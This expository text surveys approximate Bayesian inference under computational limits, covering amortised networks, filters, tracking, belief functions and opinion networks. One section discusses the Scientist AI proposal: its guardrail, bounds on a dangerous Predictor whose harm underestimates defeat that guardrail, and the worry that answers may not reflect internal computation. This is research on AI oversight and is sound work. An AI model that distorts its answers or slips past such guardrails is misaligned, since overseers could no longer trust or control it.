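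To create training data from the earlier network with a camera alarm and a radar alarm, the agent simulates 1,000 cases, drawing first whether there is a pedestrian and then whether each alarm fires. Both alarms fire in about 90 cases, and there is a pedestrian in about 72 of these. The penalty for each case is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network being trained gave to the truth. The answer with the smallest total penalty over those 90 cases is 72/90 = 0.8, which is the exact posterior, found without Bayes' formula.

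A single network has to handle every possible body of evidence, so its answer for a particular one may be worse than the best approximation it could represent. This shortfall is called the amortisation gap. An agent with time to spare can reduce it by starting a short variational optimisation from the network's output.

Unfamiliar evidence causes a more serious problem. If a combination of observations has a probability of one in ten million, a million simulated training cases will probably not include it. Rejection sampling also handles such evidence poorly, but the agent can notice the problem because it discards nearly every draw. A trained network gives no such warning, since it answers as quickly as it does for familiar evidence.

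Designers often test such networks for calibration, which means that propositions given a probability of 0.8 should be true about 80% of the time. This test can miss large errors. For example, a perfectly calibrated network could ignore the radar and give a pedestrian a probability of 1/3 whenever the camera alarm fires, because there is a pedestrian in a third of those cases. When both alarms fire, it would still give 1/3, but the posterior should be 0.8. Testing calibration separately for each combination of alarms could reveal this error, but with 100 alarms there are too many combinations to test.

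Training does not remove worst-case hardness, because a trained network is still an algorithm with a long list of numbers built in. If trained networks of polynomial size could take any Bayesian network and its evidence as input and estimate the posterior to within 0.49, then the reduction behind Dagum and Luby's hardness theorem would give every NP problem circuits of polynomial size, however long the training took. Richard Karp and Richard Lipton proved that the polynomial hierarchy would then collapse to its second level, which few theorists think possible. But the hardness theorem concerns the worst bodies of evidence of each size. It does not determine how large the errors are on evidence like that in the training data, so a designer has to measure them.

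### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, wants to apply learned inference to almost any question that people can put into words. In 2025, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" in *Superintelligent Agents pose Catastrophic Risks*. It combines a Bayesian world model, which generates causal theories, with a Bayesian inference machine, which uses them to answer questions. It is meant to understand the world without having goals of its own. LawZero, a non-profit that Bengio founded in Montreal, is developing it.

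Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, describe the current design. A neural network called the Predictor takes a statement and estimates the probability that it is true, given a prior and a fixed dataset. Most of the dataset records who claimed what, and the truth of each claim is a hidden variable that the Predictor has to estimate. It can answer directly or average over hidden statements *z* proposed by another component, the Explainer. The law of total probability requires the two routes to agree:

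$$P(X)=\sum_z P(z)\,P(X\mid z)$$

Training penalises inconsistent probabilities. It never rewards the Predictor for what happens after people read its answers, so the Predictor should have no incentive to distort them. A separate guardrail withholds an answer if the estimated risk of releasing it is too high.

The results so far are mathematical. Bengio and colleagues argue that, with enough computation, the Predictor converges to the posterior on observable statements and becomes confidently wrong only in a vanishing fraction of cases. They also bound the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor, one that underestimates harm so often that the guardrail fails. The bound is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among randomly initialised ones with about the same training loss, multiplied by the largest factor by which training can increase that share.

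Bengio and colleagues use a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot to illustrate why the first number should be small. In their example, serious harm requires 100 wrong safety judgements for each of 100 users. If 1% of Predictors make any given error and the errors are independent, the share that make all 10,000 is $10^{-20000}$. The theorem does not assume independence, and errors in learned inference are often far from independent. A network that ignores one kind of evidence, like the radar in the earlier example, makes the same mistake every time. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the bound weakens when harmful errors barely affect the training loss. They also say that neither number can be computed directly in practice, and that experiments could refute but not prove the claim that the share is small.

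Exact Bayesian inference is intractable, and Bengio and colleagues claim accuracy only in the limit of unlimited data and computation. They advise that a deployed system leave a safety margin proportional to its approximation error and abstain when it is very uncertain. This is sensible, but some questions may need an exponential amount of computation. The system would also need to know its approximation error, and the amortised network in the earlier example was confident because it ignored relevant evidence. Bengio and colleagues list as future work both efficient approximation with calibrated uncertainty and an explicit estimator of the error in predicted risk.

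Another objection is that the network's answers might not reflect what it has computed internally. Bengio and colleagues reply that the Explainer has to produce its reasoning as sentences whose probabilities feed into the answer, so training penalises explanations that do not support their conclusions. They concede that this only partly solves the problem, because the network may contain information that cannot be expressed in words.

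*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* criticises a related bound on harm that Bengio and colleagues published in 2025. That bound assumes realisability, meaning that the true theory is among those the system considers. The critique also points out that no theorem about training can stop someone from building an agent around the finished system. The 2026 paper accepts the second point and says its guarantees cover only dangers that originate in the Predictor.

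Whether a trained Predictor comes close to the posterior is an open empirical question. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* says the proposal's assumptions would benefit from empirical stress-testing. LawZero (2026) announced in July that NVIDIA had donated computing resources to train and evaluate core components. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

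### Language models as belief updaters

Current language models already state probabilities on request, without this special training. Theory gives some reason to expect them to behave like Bayesians. As *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) recounts, Xie and colleagues showed in 2022 that an ideal predictor trained on a mixture of certain random processes performs implicit Bayesian inference on the examples in its prompt. The proof relies on specific assumptions about those processes, so it doesn't show that a model reasons this way about an arbitrary prompt.

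*Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tested whether seven models obey the law of total probability, which the Scientist AI also has to meet. Each item gives some records, such as a news source's past reports, and a claim *X*. In separate conversations, the model estimates the probability of *X*, the probability that the source is careful, and the probabilities of *X* if the source is careful and if it is careless. Suppose it answers 0.7, 0.6, 0.9 and 0.3. The last three answers imply a probability of 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.66 for *X*, which does not match the direct answer of 0.7.

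Potash measures the gap in log-odds, where the log-odds of a probability *p* are log(*p*/(1 − *p*)). The gap in the example is 0.18. Near a probability of 0.5, a gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points. Potash also asked some questions in three wordings and estimated how much of the gap persisted across them, to separate inconsistent judgements from sensitivity to phrasing.

| Model | Average gap | Persistent gap | Average error against the truth |
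|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.34 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.38 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.73 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.41 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.50 |

The first two columns use different averages and partly different items, so the persistent gap can be larger than the average gap. The persistent gap is clearly above zero for GPT-6.1 Sol, DeepSeek, Gemini and Haiku. Gemini and GLM have the same average gap, but GLM's comes mostly from wording, so averaging several answers would help GLM much more than it would help Gemini.

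The models were almost always consistent on synthetic problems that stated every probability. The largest gaps occurred when a claim combined several linked sub-claims and the prompt described reliability only in words such as "usually". On those items, the average gap was 0.64 for Gemini and 0.80 for Haiku. Longer reasoning did not make answers more consistent. GPT-6.1 Sol used about 400 tokens (word fragments) of reasoning per answer, and GLM used 6,700.

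An agent could use the gap to detect likely errors, because computing it does not require knowing the truth. For every model, the average error was larger for answers with gaps above 0.5 than for those with gaps of at most 0.1, by a factor of 2.2 to 4.8. A small gap is weaker evidence that an answer is right, since a model can be consistently wrong. GPT-6.1 Sol's average error was about four times its average gap. The test also does not show how the models would perform with exponentially many cases, because the hidden variable in each of these sums has only two or three values.

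Potash's items present all the evidence at once. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) instead gave models up to 16 short pieces of evidence about a hypothesis, in 256 episodes for each of three domains, and measured how far the evidence moved them towards the truth. The odds on the truth grew most for the version of Qwen3 without extended reasoning, by a factor of about 2.7, and least for Claude Opus 5, by a factor of about 1.4. These factors would raise a probability of 0.5 to 0.73 and 0.58. A larger shift is not necessarily more Bayesian, because the correct shift depends on how strong the evidence was.

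A single stated probability also doesn't show how firmly a model should hold it. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) derives the Bayesian standard from coin flips. Suppose one agent has seen 7 heads in 10 flips, another has seen 67 in 100, and each has a prior equivalent to one extra head and one extra tail. Both give the next flip a 2/3 probability of heads. After ten more flips, all tails, the first agent should lower this to 8/22, or 0.36, but the second only to 68/112, or 0.61. A test of Bayesian updating therefore has to measure both a model's current answer and how that answer changes with new evidence.

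One way to enforce Bayes' rule is to do the arithmetic outside the language model. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes a forecaster in which the model estimates how many times more likely each new piece of evidence is if the proposition is true than if it is false. A program then adds the logarithms of these ratios to the prior log-odds. If the pieces of evidence depend on one another, the sum counts their shared information more than once, much as loopy message passing does. For example, five news stories that each favour a proposition by 3 to 1 would raise its probability from 0.5 to 0.996, but if all five copied the same agency report, the probability should rise only to 0.75. The forecaster therefore asks the model to take the earlier evidence into account when it estimates each ratio, but nothing guarantees it will do so correctly.

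Another approach, which Qiu and colleagues (2025) called Bayesian teaching, is to train a language model to imitate a Bayesian model. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) compares this with training on the correct answers, using a flight recommendation task in which the model has to infer hidden information from a few observations. Training on the outputs of an optimal Bayesian model led to nearly Bayesian behaviour, but training on the correct answers did not. Unlike the Bayesian model's outputs, which reflect only what the observations so far support, the correct answers can depend on facts that those observations do not reveal.

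The first kind of training also led the model's middle layers to encode quantities from Bayes' rule, and the model used the encoded belief to some extent when making recommendations. Transferring beliefs between the two trained models carried over part of the advantage.

This kind of training needs a teacher that can compute the posterior or a good approximation to it, so the examples must come from problems where that is feasible. A student that runs in polynomial time cannot do as well on every body of evidence unless the hardness assumptions are false. It might still do well on many ordinary problems that are too large for the teacher, but experimenters cannot compare those answers with the exact posterior. They can instead check the answers for consistency, as Potash does, or compare many forecasts with outcomes.

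## Updating beliefs in an agent that runs in real time

A robot has to revise its degrees of belief many times a second, because the world keeps changing and new sensor readings keep arriving. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) describes a drone whose parts run at different rates. Its object detector processes about 30 camera frames a second, its planner makes about 10 plans a second, and its 3D map changes about twice a second.

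At 30 frames a second, the agent has 33 milliseconds for each update. A computer that goes through a billion combinations of reports per second can handle all the combinations of 24 reports in that time. A car with three classifiers would collect 24 reports in eight frames, about a quarter of a second, so it needs a way to summarise past evidence instead of starting again from the full list.

### The Bayes filter

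The Bayes filter keeps only a belief state, which is a probability distribution over the possible states at the current moment. In each cycle, the agent predicts how the world has changed, receives an observation and updates. Boyen and Koller (2013), in *Tractable Inference for Complex Stochastic Processes*, a paper first presented in 1998, give the two formulas. Write $b_t(s)$ for the probability of state $s$ after the observation at time $t$, $T(s\to s')$ for the probability that $s$ changes into $s'$ in one cycle, and $O(e\mid s')$ for the probability of observing $e$ in state $s'$. The prediction is

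$$\bar b_{t+1}(s')=\sum_{s}b_t(s)\,T(s\to s')$$

and the update is

$$b_{t+1}(s')=\frac{\bar b_{t+1}(s')\,O(e\mid s')}{\sum_{s''}\bar b_{t+1}(s'')\,O(e\mid s'')}$$

Suppose the car's camera and radar alarms have both fired, so the car assigns a probability of 0.8 to a pedestrian being on the road. Between frames, a pedestrian leaves the road with probability 0.1, and one steps onto an empty road with probability 0.05. The predicted probability for the next frame is therefore 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.73. In that frame the camera alarm stays silent, which has probability 0.1 if there is a pedestrian and 0.8 if there is not. The updated probability is (0.73 × 0.1) / (0.73 × 0.1 + 0.27 × 0.8), or about 0.25.

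With *n* states, a cycle takes about *n*² multiplications, however long the agent has been running. The resulting beliefs are correct only if the current state contains everything about the past that affects the future or the next observation. For example, a wet lens can cause the same false alarm in frame after frame, and a filter whose state omits the lens would treat each one as independent evidence. The designer can add whether the lens is wet to the state, but each yes-or-no variable added doubles the number of states.

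### Why the belief state grows

The agent could store one probability for each variable if the variables stayed independent, but they usually don't. Suppose three cars drive in a line, and the first driver either brakes throughout or never brakes. Each of the others does whatever the driver in front did one step earlier. At step 1, the three drivers' actions are independent. At step 2, the second driver copies the first. At step 3, the third driver does what the second did at step 2, so all three do the same thing.

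Boyen and Koller give an example of a sparsely connected network in which every variable is correlated with every other by the third step, or by the second if the agent receives observations. Variable elimination sums out the previous step, which links the variables that depended on it. The exact belief state then needs a table over all the variables. For 50 yes-or-no variables, that table has about $10^{15}$ entries, too many to read or update in 33 milliseconds.

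### Boyen and Koller's approximation

In Boyen and Koller's method, the agent divides the variables into clusters and treats the clusters as independent at the start of each cycle. It predicts and updates as usual, which creates correlations between clusters, then discards these correlations by computing each cluster's distribution separately. Ten yes-or-no variables split into two clusters of five need two tables of 32 entries instead of one table of 1,024.

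One might expect the errors to build up, since the agent introduces a new one in every cycle. But random changes in the world also make old errors matter less. If an agent is wrong about whether a lens was wet an hour ago, this hardly affects its belief about the lens now. Boyen and Koller measure this forgetting by the mixing rate

$$\gamma=\min_{s_1,s_2}\sum_{s'}\min\big(T(s_1\to s'),\,T(s_2\to s')\big),$$

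which is the smallest overlap between the predictions from any two starting states. If a lens changes condition with probability 0.1 per step, a dry lens leads to "dry" and "wet" with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and a wet lens leads to them with 0.1 and 0.9. The overlap is 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2.

They prove that a prediction step reduces the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the exact and the approximate belief state by at least a factor of 1 − γ. An observation does not increase it on average. If each approximation adds an error of at most ε, the expected total is therefore at most

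$$\varepsilon+(1-\gamma)\varepsilon+(1-\gamma)^2\varepsilon+\dots=\frac{\varepsilon}{\gamma}.$$

For the lens, this is 5ε, even after a million steps.

Ten independent lenses together have a mixing rate of only about 0.002, because ten wet lenses and ten dry ones are very unlikely to lead to the same state. Boyen and Koller prove that the rate in the bound is 0.2 again if the approximate belief state also treats the lenses as independent, whatever correlations the exact belief state contains. If each cluster depends on at most *r* clusters and influences at most *q*, the rate is at least $(\gamma/r)^q$, so a cluster that influences many others weakens the guarantee considerably.

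They tested the method on a network for monitoring freeway traffic. With two clusters of five variables, each step took 0.11 seconds on a 1990s workstation, compared with 1.72 seconds for exact inference. The divergence averaged 0.0007 and did not grow over the run. On a network for a water purification plant, the method was 31 times as fast as exact inference. Accuracy depended heavily on the choice of clusters. Three clusters that ignored the structure of the traffic network gave an average divergence of 0.13.

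The theoretical bound was far too pessimistic for the traffic network. The network's mixing rate was $4\times10^{-8}$, which would allow the total error to reach 25 million times the error of a single step. The bound also limits only the average error over possible observations, so the error can be large after an unlikely sequence, such as the start of an accident. It does not limit the error for facts that never change, such as the position of a wall, because their mixing rate is zero.

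### Particle filters

Another standard approximation, which Laskey (2019), in *Inference in Dynamic Bayesian Networks*, teaches alongside Boyen and Koller's, represents the belief state by a sample. A particle filter keeps perhaps 1,000 guesses, called particles, each of which specifies a complete state. A cycle has three steps:

1. Move each particle to a new state drawn at random from the transition probabilities.
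2. Weight each particle by the probability of the new observation in its state.
3. Draw 1,000 new particles from the old ones, with replacement and in proportion to the weights.

In the pedestrian example, 800 particles start with a pedestrian and 200 start without one. After the first step, about 730 include a pedestrian. When the camera alarm stays silent, each of these gets a weight of 0.1 and each of the other 270 gets 0.8, so the total weights of the two groups are 73 and 216. After the third step, about 253 of the 1,000 particles include a pedestrian, consistent with the exact probability of 0.25.

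The third step, drawing new particles, distinguishes a particle filter from likelihood weighting. Without it, each particle's weights would be multiplied together from one cycle to the next until a single particle had almost all of the total weight. Drawing new particles directs the computation towards states that still fit the evidence, but it also copies some particles and loses others. The resulting loss of variety, called particle depletion, is the typical way particle filters fail.

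Suppose the probability that a child is standing behind a parked van is one in 10,000. With 1,000 particles, there is a 90% chance that none includes the child. If the transition model does not allow a child to appear there later, no evidence can restore that possibility. The k-l-x method of simplifying belief functions has the same weakness, since it also drops unlikely states.

Depletion can make an agent certain of something without any evidence. Suppose 500 particles represent the camera as misaligned, 500 represent it as aligned, and no observation bears on the question. Redrawing the particles changes the split slightly at random each cycle. On average, one group disappears after about 1,400 cycles, leaving the agent certain. At 30 cycles a second, this takes about 46 seconds.

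One precaution is to redraw only when the weights have become very unequal. A common measure of this is the effective number of particles, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. After the silent alarm, it is 289² / 180.1, or about 464 out of 1,000. Many designers redraw when it falls below half the total number of particles. They may also add small random changes to the copies, or replace a few particles with random ones. An agent can notice some failures by watching the average weight, which drops suddenly if no particle explains the new observation. This check does not help with the child behind the van while the child stays hidden.

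More variables require many more particles. If an accurate observation of one object rules out nine tenths of the particles, observations of ten objects leave about one particle in ten billion. Trackers therefore tend to run a separate filter for each object.

### Planning with uncertain beliefs

A planner can use the belief state to choose between actions, including actions that gather information. In a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, a policy assigns an action to every belief state. A car that assigns a probability of 0.25 to a pedestrian being present might slow down so that its camera has time to take another image. Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that finding the best achievable outcome in a POMDP is PSPACE-hard. PSPACE is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes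 every problem that a polynomial-time algorithm with a #P oracle can solve.

Practical planners often simulate each action from a sample of possible states, called particles, and compare the average results. The planner therefore does not account for any possibility missing from the particles. If a child is behind a van but no particle includes the child, no simulation of driving past at full speed will show the car hitting the child.

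### Matching detections to objects

A tracker that keeps a separate filter for each object must match detections to objects before it can update the filters. The correct match is often unclear when several pedestrians are close together. *Implementation of a Multiple Target Tracking Filter on an Adiabatic Quantum Computer* (2021) describes the usual model, in which each object produces at most one detection per scan and each detection comes from at most one object.

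Suppose first that there are three objects and three detections, with no misses or false alarms. The table shows how well each detection fits each object's predicted position.

| | Detection 1 | Detection 2 | Detection 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object 1 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Object 2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Object 3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

There are six ways to match them. The weight of each is the product of three entries:

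| Detections of objects 1, 2 and 3 | Weight |
|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 0.432 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 0.032 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 0.081 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 0.006 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 0.006 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 0.006 |

The total, 0.563, is the permanent of the first table. The first two matchings assign detection 1 to object 1, so the probability that detection 1 belongs to object 1 is 0.464 / 0.563, or 0.82. Dividing the first row by its own sum gives only 0.8 / 1.2 = 0.67, because that calculation doesn't take into account that detection 2 fits object 2 better.

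With 20 objects there are about $2.4\times10^{18}$ matchings. Herbert Ryser's 1963 formula computes the permanent of an *n* × *n* table in roughly $n2^n$ steps, which is about 21 million for 20 objects. For 40 objects it takes $4.4\times10^{13}$ steps, or 12 hours at a billion steps per second.

Williams and Lau (2012), in *Approximate evaluation of marginal association probabilities with belief propagation*, allow for missed objects and false alarms. They say that calculating the matching probabilities exactly is believed to be #P-complete. A reduction from the permanent confirms that it is #P-hard. The reduction takes a table of 0s and 1s and multiplies every entry by a very large number *W*. The total weight of all matchings, including incomplete ones, then has the permanent of the original table as its leading digit in base *W*. This total can be computed with an oracle for the matching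 probabilities, because the probability that an object was missed is the total without that object divided by the total with it. Removing the objects one at a time and combining these ratios gives the full total.

### What trackers do instead

Most trackers begin with gating, which rules out detections too far from an object's predicted position. If this separates 20 objects into five groups of four that share no detections, each group has at most 24 complete matchings to check. But in a dense crowd, every detection may be within range of every object, and exact methods still take exponential time.

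Another approach is to average over only the most likely matchings. The best one takes polynomial time to find, even though adding up all of them is hard. Message passing instead approximates the full sum. Let $w_{ij}$ be how many times as likely it is that detection *j* came from object *i* as that the object was missed and the detection is a false alarm. The tracker starts with every $\nu_{ij}$ equal to 1 and repeats

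$$\mu_{ij}=\frac{w_{ij}}{1+\sum_{k\ne j}w_{ik}\nu_{ik}},\qquad \nu_{ij}=\frac{1}{1+\sum_{k\ne i}\mu_{kj}}$$

until the values settle. The probability that object *i* has detection *j* is then approximately proportional to $w_{ij}\nu_{ij}$, with 1 as the corresponding value for a miss. The factor $\nu_{ij}$ is small when another object fits the detection well.

The next table compares these methods on the probability that object 1 has detection 1. The last column allows misses and false alarms, and its weights are ten times the entries in the original table, so $w_{11}$ is 8. Without misses and false alarms, the message-passing formulas have no "1 +" in either denominator.

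| Method | No misses or false alarms | Misses and false alarms possible |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| Normalising the row alone | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| Gating that removes the two entries of 0.1 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Two most likely matchings | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Message passing | 1.00 | 0.71 |

Message passing gives a value close to the exact one in the realistic case, but it is badly overconfident in the idealised case, where repeated rounds eliminate every matching except the most likely. Williams and Lau prove that the messages always converge if objects can be missed and false alarms can occur, and report that the method compares well with earlier ones in accuracy and computing time. For 100 objects and 100 detections, 50 rounds update a million messages, which takes a modern computer a few milliseconds.

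Sampling offers a stronger guarantee. Mark Jerrum, Alistair Sinclair and Eric Vigoda proved in 2001 that a randomised algorithm can approximate the permanent of any table without negative entries to within a chosen relative error in polynomial time. The algorithm needs no satisfiability solver, unlike approximate counting for general formulas. Later versions take roughly $n^7$ steps, which is over a billion for 20 objects. Williams and Lau also find that the computation required by sampling methods with such guarantees limits their practical use. *Roos' Matrix Permanent Approximation Bounds for Data Association Probabilities* (2018) proposes faster approximations with error bounds for trackers that keep only the best few hypotheses.

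Even computing the permanent exactly would solve the problem for only one frame. *Approximating the Permanent by Sampling from Adaptive Partitions* (2019) explains that the exact filter for several objects has to maintain a joint distribution over all their states, and that both its prediction and update steps are intractable. Three objects have six possible matchings per frame, so after 30 frames there are $6^{30}$, or about $2\times10^{23}$, possible histories.

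Joint probabilistic data association, a widely used method, avoids this by merging the histories after each frame. According to *Marginal multi-Bernoulli filters* (2012), the method replaces the joint distribution over matchings with the product of the separate probabilities for each object. This is the same kind of approximation as Boyen and Koller's, with one cluster per object.

The method also discards the rule that two objects cannot share a detection. In the first example, objects 1 and 2 have detection 1 with probabilities 0.82 and 0.15, so the product gives a 13% probability that both have it, although this is impossible. When two pedestrians walk close together and each detection fits both equally well, the method moves both position estimates towards the midpoint. The tracks can then merge, and the car may place both people where neither is standing.

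### Evidential grids

Some vehicles avoid the matching problem by estimating whether each patch of ground is occupied, without identifying objects. An evidential occupancy grid divides the area around the vehicle into cells and keeps a belief function for each. A cell has only two states, free and occupied, so its belief function needs three masses, one for each state and one for "unknown".

Suppose one laser scan gives a cell a mass of 0.6 on "occupied" and 0.4 on "unknown", and the next gives 0.5 on "free" and 0.5 on "unknown". The conflict is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. Dempster's rule then gives 0.3 / 0.7 = 0.43 to "occupied" and 0.2 / 0.7 = 0.29 each to "free" and "unknown". A Bayesian grid would store a single probability, which could not distinguish a cell with contradictory evidence from one that no sensor has seen. The conflict is also useful because it may mean that something has moved out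 of the cell.

A square area 100 metres wide with 20-centimetre cells has 250,000 cells. Each combination by Dempster's rule takes nine multiplications per cell, or 2.25 million altogether, which fits easily into a 33-millisecond cycle. The amount of computation per combination stays small however many scans arrive, because each calculation involves only two states.

The drawback of the grid is that it treats every cell as independent. A parking sensor that measures distance but hardly any direction might show with certainty 0.9 that something is in at least one of ten cells along an arc. Any one of those cells could still be free, so each cell's mass stays on "unknown". The grid therefore gives no support to the proposition that the arc is blocked, although the evidence supports it to degree 0.9. A car could treat every unknown cell as blocked, but then it would also stop for areas it hadn't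 scanned. Representing the evidence about the whole arc would require assigning mass to sets of joint states. Ten cells have 1024 joint states, so there are $2^{1024}$ such sets.

Assuming that successive scans are independent also causes errors. If a reflection produces the same false "occupied" report with certainty 0.6 in five scans in a row, Dempster's rule raises the belief that the cell is occupied to $1-0.4^5$, or about 0.99. Designers often limit this by moving part of each cell's mass back to "unknown" in every cycle, which also lets old evidence fade.

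### Learning something for certain

An agent that keeps its individual reports, as in the multi-layer belief model, has to revise them when it learns that some states are impossible. The original model had no procedure for this. Manes (2026), in *Updating Uncertain Evidence*, adds one. When the agent learns for certain that the actual state is in a set Φ, it revises its evidence as follows:

1. Remove from every reported set the states outside Φ.
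2. Drop any report whose set is now empty.
3. If several reports now name the same set, merge them into one with certainty $1-\prod_i(1-p_i)$.

Suppose a laboratory rules out parasites and autoimmune disease in the earlier patient with a fever. The respiratory symptoms (0.9) and the inflammation markers (0.95) now both support "bacterium or virus", so they merge into one report with certainty 1 − 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.995. The report about animals supported only parasites, so it drops out. The neurological tests now support "virus" alone with certainty 0.85, and spoiled food still supports intoxication with certainty 0.2. Combining these reports by Dempster's rule raises the belief in a virus from 0.76 to 0.85.

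The agent must also recompute which arguments it accepts as justifications. Suppose it accepts only arguments consistent with all the others, and its evidence consists of {1}, {2}, {1, 2, 3} and {1, 2, 4}. Both {1, 2, 3} and {1, 2, 4} are acceptable. If the agent then learns that the state is 3 or 4, restricting these two sets to those states gives {3} and {4}, which contradict each other. Only {3, 4} now meets the agent's standard. Manes therefore reapplies the original standard to the revised evidence. With the settings that reproduce Dempster's rule, this procedure agrees with Dempster-Shafer conditioning under mild assumptions.

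Manes proves that the revision takes time polynomial in the size of its input, but the input includes a list of every argument that the agent can build from its evidence. This list may be exponentially longer than the evidence. If 50 tests each exclude a different disease out of 50, the intersections of their results alone produce about $10^{15}$ sets. The polynomial bound therefore doesn't guarantee that an agent starting with 50 test results can revise its beliefs quickly.

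The agent can revise its stored evidence with little computation because the three steps above use only the reports, not the list. For 100 reports, they take at most about 10,000 comparisons of sets. The agent can also check whether a given set is an argument without listing the others. For each state in the set, it intersects all the reports that contain that state and checks that the result stays inside the set.

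Calculating a degree of belief from the revised evidence remains #P-hard. Manes defines the new belief as a sum over all subsets of the remaining reports. If Φ contains every state, conditioning on it changes nothing, so a fast method for computing the new beliefs would also compute the old ones. Pinto Prieto and colleagues proved that computing the old beliefs is #P-hard.

Evidence that is certain can still make a particular calculation much easier. If Φ contains six states, at most 63 different reports remain after merging, however many the agent started with, and Dempster's rule needs running totals for only 64 sets. An agent with a compiled circuit doesn't need to revise its reports, because it can mark the states outside Φ as excluded and evaluate the circuit again. But few sensors rule anything out with certainty, and Manes leaves updating on uncertain evidence to future work.

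### Learning from other agents

Agents can also learn from one another's opinions, but this is difficult because the opinions may share sources. It may look easier than processing raw evidence because each opinion summarises a great deal of it.

Suppose Alice, Bob, Carol and Dana are considering a yes-or-no question, and each answer is equally likely at first. Alice can see what Bob and Carol say, and Bob and Carol can both see what Dana says. Bob and Carol each have private evidence that is right 70% of the time, Dana has evidence that is right 90% of the time, and Alice has none. Bob and Carol both first say "no", then switch to "yes" after Dana says "yes".

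Alice can work out what Dana said. The odds in favour of "yes" are 9 from Dana and 3/7 each from Bob and Carol, so the combined odds are 9 × (3/7)², or about 1.65, which is a probability of 0.62. If she treated the two switches as responses to separate sources, she would count Dana's evidence twice and arrive at 0.94. In a large network, she would have to trace many such overlapping influences.

Hązła, Jadbabaie and colleagues (2017) study the general problem in *Bayesian Decision Making in Groups is Hard*. In their model, every agent receives one private signal and knows who can see whom. In each round, all the agents announce which answer they consider more likely, then update on their neighbours' announcements. The first update is easy because the initial announcements reveal the private signals, so the agent can add up the log-likelihood ratios. Later announcements depend on earlier ones.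 A general method is to list every combination of private signals and eliminate those that conflict with what the agent has seen, but this takes exponential time and memory.

They prove that finding the correct announcement is NP-hard as early as round 2, counting from round 0. The proof turns a graph into a network of agents. If 85% of the graph's nodes are enough to touch every edge, one agent's posterior is close to 1 for one answer. If at least 99.9% are needed, the posterior is close to 1 for the other answer. Telling these two kinds of graph apart is NP-hard, so even an efficient method that could only tell near-certainty of "yes" from near-certainty of "no" would solve every problem in NP efficiently. The same holds if the agents announce their posteriors instead of their preferred answers.

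*Reasoning in Bayesian Opinion Exchange Networks Is PSPACE-Hard* (Hązła, Jadbabaie and colleagues, 2018) strengthens the result for agents that announce only their preferred answers. It shows that telling a posterior near 0 from one near 1 is PSPACE-hard. The proof encodes formulas with alternating quantifiers. Each further alternation takes two more rounds of discussion, in which one agent's announcement gives the next agent the answer to a simpler problem. The paper also shows that the calculation is #P-hard if the agents announce exact posteriors. After two rounds, the odds computed by one agent are almost exactly the number of solutions of a formula divided by $2^N$, where *N* is the number of variables, so multiplying the odds by $2^N$ and rounding gives the number of solutions.

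These results qualify Robert Aumann's theorem that rational agents with the same prior cannot agree to disagree once they know each other's posteriors. Agents in a connected network eventually agree by exchanging opinions, but the known bound on the number of rounds is *n* × $2^n$ for *n* agents, and each round may require an intractable calculation. Hązła and colleagues suggest that this might help explain why honest, well-meaning people keep disagreeing.

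This is a worst-case result, so ordinary networks may be much easier. Hązła and colleagues do not claim that hard networks are common, and they give a polynomial-time method for transitive networks, in which everyone also sees everyone their neighbours see. If Alice could hear Dana directly, she would not need to infer anything from Bob's and Carol's change of mind. Updating also takes polynomial time when the signals are normally distributed and the agents announce their exact beliefs.

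Designers of artificial agents can also decide what the agents transmit. If Bob and Carol passed on the original signals with a label for each source, Alice could discard the duplicate and add up the rest, but the messages would be longer.

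## Judging an agent that cannot compute its beliefs exactly

Suppose a car has 100 overlapping reports and 33 milliseconds to decide whether to brake. The evidence supports "there is a pedestrian ahead" to degree 0.4, but an exact calculation would take far too long, so the car uses a quick approximation and gets 0.3. Has it done anything wrong? Some philosophers hold that an agent isn't required to match a number that no agent could find in time. Others treat 0.4 as a target and judge the car by how close it comes. Some computer scientists would judge the car's program instead of its belief, and some logicians redefine belief so that a limited reasoner can meet the definition.

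### What we can ask of a finite reasoner

Gilbert Harman argued in *Change in View* (1986) that extensive reasoning with probabilities is "too complicated for mere finite beings". An agent that updates by conditioning has to be ready for every combination of evidence it might receive. If ten pieces of evidence might each be true or false, the agent must store about a thousand probabilities for each proposition it cares about, and with thirty pieces it must store about a billion.

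Christopher Cherniak made a similar argument about yes-or-no beliefs in *Minimal Rationality*, published the same year. A machine that checks each line of a truth table in the time light takes to cross a proton would need more than 20 billion years to check whether 138 independent beliefs are consistent. Cherniak concluded that a rational agent has to make some of the inferences its beliefs allow, but not all of them. The argument relies on the principle that "ought" implies "can", which means that an agent is not at fault for failing to make an inference it cannot make.

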